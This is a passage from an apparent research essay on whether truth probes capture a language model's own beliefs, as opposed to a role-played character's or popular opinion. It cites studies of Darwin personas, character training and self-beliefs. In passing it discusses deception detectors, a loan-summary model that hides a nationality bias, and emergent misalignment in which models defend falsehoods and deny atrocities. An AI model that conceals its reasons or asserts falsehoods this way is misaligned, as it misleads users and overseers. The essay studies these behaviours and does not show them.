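Accuracy means that the judgments read from the representation are mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. Current probes meet this requirement for simple, settled facts. Researchers need such facts for testing, but most Westerners also believe nearly all of them, and anyone can check them online. A probe that detected what most Westerners believe would therefore do just as well on these tests.

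Coherence means that a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts, that paraphrases get the same verdict, and that the verdict on "A and B" fits the verdicts on A and B. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. For example, a coherent probe should judge the number of stars in the Milky Way to be either odd or even, but not both. Probes are partly coherent, and more so in more capable models. Bao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B probes trained on single statements beat chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", but a probe can beat chance and still give many incoherent verdicts.

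Stricter tests of coherence could help rule out that a probe is reading popular opinion. Suppose one person believes both A and B, a second believes only A, and a third believes only B. Most believe A and most believe B, but only one believes "A and B". Majority opinion can therefore be incoherent even when each person's beliefs are coherent. These tests don't help with Anna, whose beliefs may be perfectly coherent.

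Uniformity means the same method of reading beliefs works across subjects. The evidence for it is mixed. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on question answering. But Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that common probes transferred poorly between cities, medicines and words, and Jayabahu's failed transfer from stated to inferred bits also counts against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this requirement as partly practical, because a model might track truth in a piecemeal way that researchers could hardly use.

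Use means that the model relies on the representation to decide what to write. For example, if researchers push the activations for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood, a model asked what to take out in the rain should stop recommending an umbrella. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that steering along a truth direction affected correct words more than random ones, by 0.44 standard deviations for their own probe and 0.16 for a simpler one. In Jayabahu's game, steering the fully trained Gemma along the direction that best revealed the truth made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. In the instructed version, steering with the probe that was worse at reading the truth changed the answers more. Good evidence of use would need tests like the umbrella example, where the claim matters but nobody asks about it.

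Current probes clearly meet only the accuracy requirement, and only for simple facts. Even a probe that met all four requirements might be reading someone else's belief instead of the model's. If Anna is well informed, the model's representation of her beliefs could be accurate, coherent and uniform, and the model would use it whenever somebody asked what she thinks. To tell whose belief a probe reads, researchers also need cases in which Anna and the model disagree.

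### Finding cases where the belief is known

Such cases are hard to find because researchers have to know what the model believes before they can check a probe. Smith and colleagues describe this problem for deception detectors, where researchers must also judge what the model intends. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be deceiving her, or it may have only learned to answer wrongly when it sees the name. The same doubt applies to a model rewarded for giving rivals the wrong bit.

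Another of their examples is a model that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality, and it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. The model may have planned to conceal its reason, or training may only have given it a habit of harsher wording. A detector that did not flag the summaries would be wrong in the first case and right in the second.

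Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers can ignore the model's intentions and look only for statements it believes to be false, but they still have to establish what it believes. They can take labels from the model's written reasoning, a method Smith and colleagues considered sound for the models of 2025 but perhaps not for later ones. They can train a model to deceive, but this raises the same questions about belief and motive. Or they can build a detector on simple cases and hope it works on complicated ones.

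Implanted beliefs partly solve this problem, because researchers choose what the model learns and can test how firmly it holds a claim before they use a probe. They could implant both true and false claims, then write prompts covering all 16 combinations of whether the claim is true, whether the model was trained to believe or reject it, whether Anna believes it, and whether the task requires the model to affirm it. A probe that followed the implanted belief in all 16 could not be reading the truth, Anna's opinion or the required answer. It might still be reading what the training documents said, so some of the claims should be conclusions that no document states and the model has to infer.

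## Does speaking as a character change what the model believes?

Role-play offers many cases where a character and the model should disagree. For example, a model that denies knowing about DNA while playing Charles Darwin can explain it in the next conversation. While playing Darwin, the model may still represent the facts about DNA as true, or the role may change what it treats as true until the role ends.

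### Who would hold the belief?

The question is hard partly because it is unclear what "the model" refers to. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a simulator that can play any number of characters, including the helpful assistant. On this account, a character can appear to have beliefs, but the simulator has none of its own, so a model playing Darwin has no view of DNA apart from the character's. The paper is mainly about models that have not yet been trained as chatbots.

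They illustrate the idea with a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot has to think of an object. A person would pick one at the start, but the model only has to keep its answers consistent with one another. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well, because it had not settled on either one.

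The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), credits chatbots with quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if an observer can make sense of its behaviour by supposing that it believes something. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs by this definition. Chalmers attributes a chatbot's quasi-beliefs to a thread, the series of computations that pass on one conversation's history, even if different machines or models produce successive replies. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that a single instruction to play a villain would reverse these quasi-beliefs, so they look more like predictions that depend on the context than like states of mind.

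In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) attribute beliefs to the characters a model plays. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose beliefs and preferences largely determine what users see. They compare the underlying model to an author. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. Similarly, a model playing Darwin may still know about DNA and leave it out, or may lack that knowledge while in character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour their account covers.

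It is also disputed whether the Assistant differs from any other character. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* recounts an exchange in which Chalmers held that Claude "realizes" the Assistant instead of playing it. Lindsey replied that the same model will also write John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript, and it would be odd to say that it realizes Kennedy. The post partly agrees with Chalmers, because the model's surroundings fit the role of the Assistant but not that of Kennedy. A model that takes itself for an AI assistant finds users and code interpreters where it expects them, while one that takes itself for Kennedy can't phone his wife. This is a reason to expect training with real feedback to favour the Assistant, but nobody has tried training a model to write code as Kennedy.

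Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, think three candidates for what holds the beliefs are worth keeping: the model as it runs in one conversation, a persona within one conversation, and a persona across all the conversations in which the model adopts it. Suppose the Assistant explains DNA and then, in the same conversation, the Darwin persona denies it. On the first view, a single believer has either changed its mind or started pretending. On the other two, there are two believers who disagree, and neither has to be pretending.

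### Branching one line of reasoning

Experiments can't settle which of these should be called the believer, but they can measure how much a belief depends on the model and how much on the conversation. Smolin and Wilder ran something close to the twenty-questions test on two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model reason several times from the same starting text about a case, such as whether a certain player in Werewolf was the werewolf. They then continued each piece of reasoning in several separate branches, asking for a probability in each.

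If reasoning made no lasting difference, two answers from the same branch would differ as much as two answers from different branches. Smolin and Wilder measured the share of the variation that comes from the branch:

share = variance between branches / (variance between branches + variance within branches)

The share was typically about 0.5, as it would be if the standard deviation were 10 percentage points both for the branches' averages and for the answers within each branch.

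A model's stated probabilities generally predicted its decisions better, sometimes much better, when both came from the same branch, and the same was true when predicting probabilities from decisions. Evidence from a different branch usually still helped. So different runs of a model share much of their view of a case, and each run's own reasoning adds to that view or changes it.

The branching experiment has the same ambiguity as the game. A model whose reasoning leads it to suspect a player might then believe that the player is the werewolf, or might only be continuing its own text consistently. The experiment also used uncertain cases, where reasoning ought to matter. Answers about a settled fact, such as the existence of DNA, should vary much less. The experiment didn't involve a character, although the same method could test whether answers cluster by role.

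### Darwin and the aether

To test roles directly, Sturgeon and colleagues chose ten historical people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Machiavelli, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, they collected 120 false statements that the person would have accepted (for example, that an invisible aether carries light waves) and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Since all the statements are false, a measure of truth alone should give the two sets similar scores.

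They gave the roles to Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B in four ways. The first was a prompt describing the character. The second was a set of up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life that left out the person's name. The third was finetuning on 300 answers in character. The fourth, Open Character Training, starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. Another model writes answers that follow the description, and the original model is trained to prefer those answers to its own out-of-character ones. It is then finetuned on self-descriptions in character.

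For comparison, they finetuned models on bad medical advice. This kind of narrow training can make a model give harmful answers about unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

With the prompt, Llama gave the character's identity every time, and after finetuning on answers it did so 98.4 per cent of the time. With the life stories, it did so about half the time, mostly for famous people.

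To test whether the model's beliefs changed too, the researchers used truth probes, scaled so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also adapted two of Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth. After the model asserted a claim, they either told it that many experts disagree or asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows the main results for Llama.

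| Training | Rise in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Models trained on answers spoke fluently as Darwin but backed down easily. When a claim was true and the character would have known it, they defended it 64.9 per cent of the time. They often took back a falsehood while still speaking as the character, so they had kept the role and lacked only commitment to the claim. This fits *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which reports that Llama often takes on a human role at once but, when asked directly, seems aware that it is role-playing.

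Sturgeon and colleagues looked at truths that the character's contemporaries would have denied. Training on answers lowered the scores of these truths by only 0.04 more than the scores of truths the contemporaries accepted. After Open Character Training, the difference was 0.146, and the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original Llama did. A model lightly trained to play Darwin therefore seems to keep its view of DNA, but to start losing it with deeper training.

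### The smaller effect in role-play

Even a prompt to speak as a character had some effect on the probes. In one layer of Llama, it lowered the probe's raw output by 1.88 for falsehoods the character would reject, 0.91 for falsehoods the character would accept, and 2.38 for obviously true statements. Sturgeon and colleagues call the smaller drop for accepted falsehoods "selective protection", and they found it with all four methods.

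The gap shows only that the role pulled these claims down less than others, not that the model slightly believes in the aether. The controls further weaken the case for such a belief. On Llama, the gap was 0.88 with the character's own life story, 0.67 when the researchers replaced it with facts about other historical people, and 0.33 with encyclopedia facts about subjects such as Antarctica. Much of the effect of a life story on Llama therefore does not depend on whose life it describes. On Qwen, only the character's own story produced a gap.

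The model does carry information about what the character would accept. The researchers trained a second probe to separate falsehoods the character would accept from those he would reject, and it was right 95.2 per cent of the time. Its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth probe's. What Darwin would say and what is true therefore seem to be separate in Llama's activations, much as Anna's belief and the narrator's reality were in the cup experiments.

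### Measuring with a ruler that moves

Finetuning, like context, can rotate a model's truth direction, so the original probe may miss a real change in belief or indicate one that didn't happen. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on each finetuned model. They kept the original probe for prompts and life stories, which don't change the model's weights.

But a new probe may fit something other than truth, so the researchers also checked the results with the old one. The change under emergent misalignment was larger with the old probe. For statements denying historical atrocities, it was 0.48, compared with 0.29 with the new probe. The results for Open Character Training depended more on the choice of probe. In layer 56 of Llama, the gap between accepted and rejected falsehoods grew by 0.201 with the new probes and by only 0.04 with the old one. When the researchers kept the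 old direction but reset the points for 0 and 1 on the trained model, the gap grew by 0.39. All three estimates are positive, so there is good evidence of a shift, but its size depends heavily on the method.

The numbers in the table also measure different things. The 0.05 and 0.28 are changes in a score from before training to after, while the 0.124 is how far accepted falsehoods gained on rejected ones. The 0.124 also comes from layer 30 and the 0.28 from layer 56. The layer matters because the original probe could not separate true statements from false ones in Llama's chat format at layers 24 to 30. A fairer comparison of the two kinds of character training uses layer 56, new probes and the same gap for both. Open Character Training then scores 0.201 and training on answers scores −0.029, so the deeper method does seem to have an effect that the lighter one doesn't.

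Comparisons with emergent misalignment are harder because the claims tested are different. The 0.28 is an average over two categories, denial of atrocities and praise for the people who committed them. The 56 per cent covers all 13 categories tested, including plain errors such as the claim that K2 is the tallest mountain. The character models also had a prompt naming their character during these tests.

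One experiment removed some of these differences by training Llama on about 7,000 examples of either bad medical advice or Ada Lovelace's answers, with the same settings. With bad medical advice, the truth score rose by 0.44 and the model defended its false claims 45.8 per cent of the time. With Lovelace's answers, the score rose by 0.17 and the model defended its false claims 3.3 per cent of the time. The amount of training therefore can't explain why emergent misalignment went deeper, though the two models' claims still differed.

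### A changed worldview or a dishonest character

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes its worldview. The probe results support this for atrocities, but not for everything the misaligned model said. Its probe scores for ordinary factual errors rose by only 0.01, yet it defended those errors at high rates. It also stood by falsehoods more often than truths, at 56 per cent compared with 35. If it had only acquired new beliefs, it would have no reason to defend the true ones less firmly.

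Marks and colleagues' explanation fits this better. They treat training on harmful answers as evidence about the Assistant's character, which favours malicious or sarcastic characters. A malicious character will defend a claim about K2 without believing it, so insisting on a falsehood is weak evidence of belief unless the probe's output also changes. The effect is also limited, since Llama gave misaligned answers to only 6 per cent of open-ended questions.

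### Learning a belief from reactions

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on a speaker who, unlike Darwin, had no name or worldview that the model had read about. They started from the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, which holds that one belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes how a person reacts to, explains and copes with events.

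For each of six beliefs (worthless, unlovable, incapable and their opposites), the researchers had GPT-4o write roughly 343 brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. The events and prompts were the same for every belief, and the reactions almost never named the belief. The researchers trained ten models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on one belief at a time. They then presented situations written by clinicians, each with six possible replies, and recorded which reply the model gave the highest probability. The main results cover kinds of question left out of the training, such as what the speaker remembers or why something went wrong.

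Before training, a given belief accounted for a sixth of the choices on average. In all ten models, training on a belief raised its share by 14 to 24 percentage points. The trained belief made up about half of the choices with the same tone, compared with a third expected by chance, so a general shift towards gloom or cheerfulness can't explain the increase. The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised the share of "worthless" more than that of "unlovable". Clinicians also found those two the hardest negative beliefs to tell apart.

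The belief also affected whether models said what they knew. Wu and colleagues gave factual questions to models trained as incapable and models trained as capable. The two did about equally well when "I don't know" was not an option. When it was, the incapable version chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both could answer correctly, even though nothing in its training had mentioned factual questions.

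These models didn't become broadly harmful. They gave misaligned answers to at most 0.1 per cent of the questions that researchers use to detect emergent misalignment, compared with 8.9 to 17.4 per cent for models that have it.

Attribution reduced the effect of the sentences but did not remove it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the spread to other kinds of question fell from 22.0 to 16.5 points when the same sentences appeared as another person's, after the words "Sam thought", and to 11.2 when they were presented as examples on a therapy worksheet. Training on Sam's thoughts changed the models' judgements of Sam more than their judgements of themselves, so they had partly learned whose thoughts these were. Disclaimers on false documents likewise changed what models learned without keeping the content out.

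There is good evidence that the effect is broad, but not yet that it is deep. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the belief survives contrary evidence or a long conversation. In Llama 3.1 8B, much of the effect was a preference for certain replies regardless of the situation. After the researchers subtracted each reply's score in a neutral setting, the shift fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular.

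### When a role stays a role

The two studies used similar amounts of first-person text, about 300 answers for each character and 343 for each belief, so quantity alone doesn't explain why the models changed so little in one and so much in the other. The prompts may be the reason. Darwin's answers came with a prompt that named him, and a model that can already play Darwin can predict them without changing what it believes about DNA. Wu and colleagues used one prompt for all six beliefs, which told the model that it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. Nothing in that prompt explained the replies, so the model could predict them better only by changing how it answers in general. The shift also kept 44 to 88 per cent of its size with an ordinary assistant prompt or no prompt.

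Other results fit this explanation. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which training on insecure code made a model broadly misaligned, but the same code had no such effect when the user's prompt had asked for insecure code. Similarly, when Slocum and colleagues included an instruction to pretend in the training text, their model did not believe the false claims once the instruction was removed. In both cases, the training text contained a reason for the words other than the speaker's own view.

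Using a named character does not fully protect a model's beliefs, since Open Character Training used the same people and still changed Llama's view of them and of modern science. The two studies also differ in what they taught. A model has read a great deal of evidence for DNA but very little about whether it is a capable person, so its beliefs about itself are probably much easier to change. A role can also affect behaviour without training. When Wu and colleagues put the belief in the prompt, they reproduced its effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model.

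Whether the Assistant's answers change after it stops playing a role matters in practice to chatbot users, even if Darwin and the Assistant are considered separate believers. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same answers from Darwin, one with a prompt that names him and the other with an ordinary assistant prompt. They would then give both copies the ordinary prompt, ask about DNA, challenge the answers, and set a task that depends on DNA without mentioning it, such as advising on how to settle a paternity dispute. If the prompt explains the difference between the studies, the first copy should suggest a DNA test, and the second should be more likely to suggest looking for a family resemblance.
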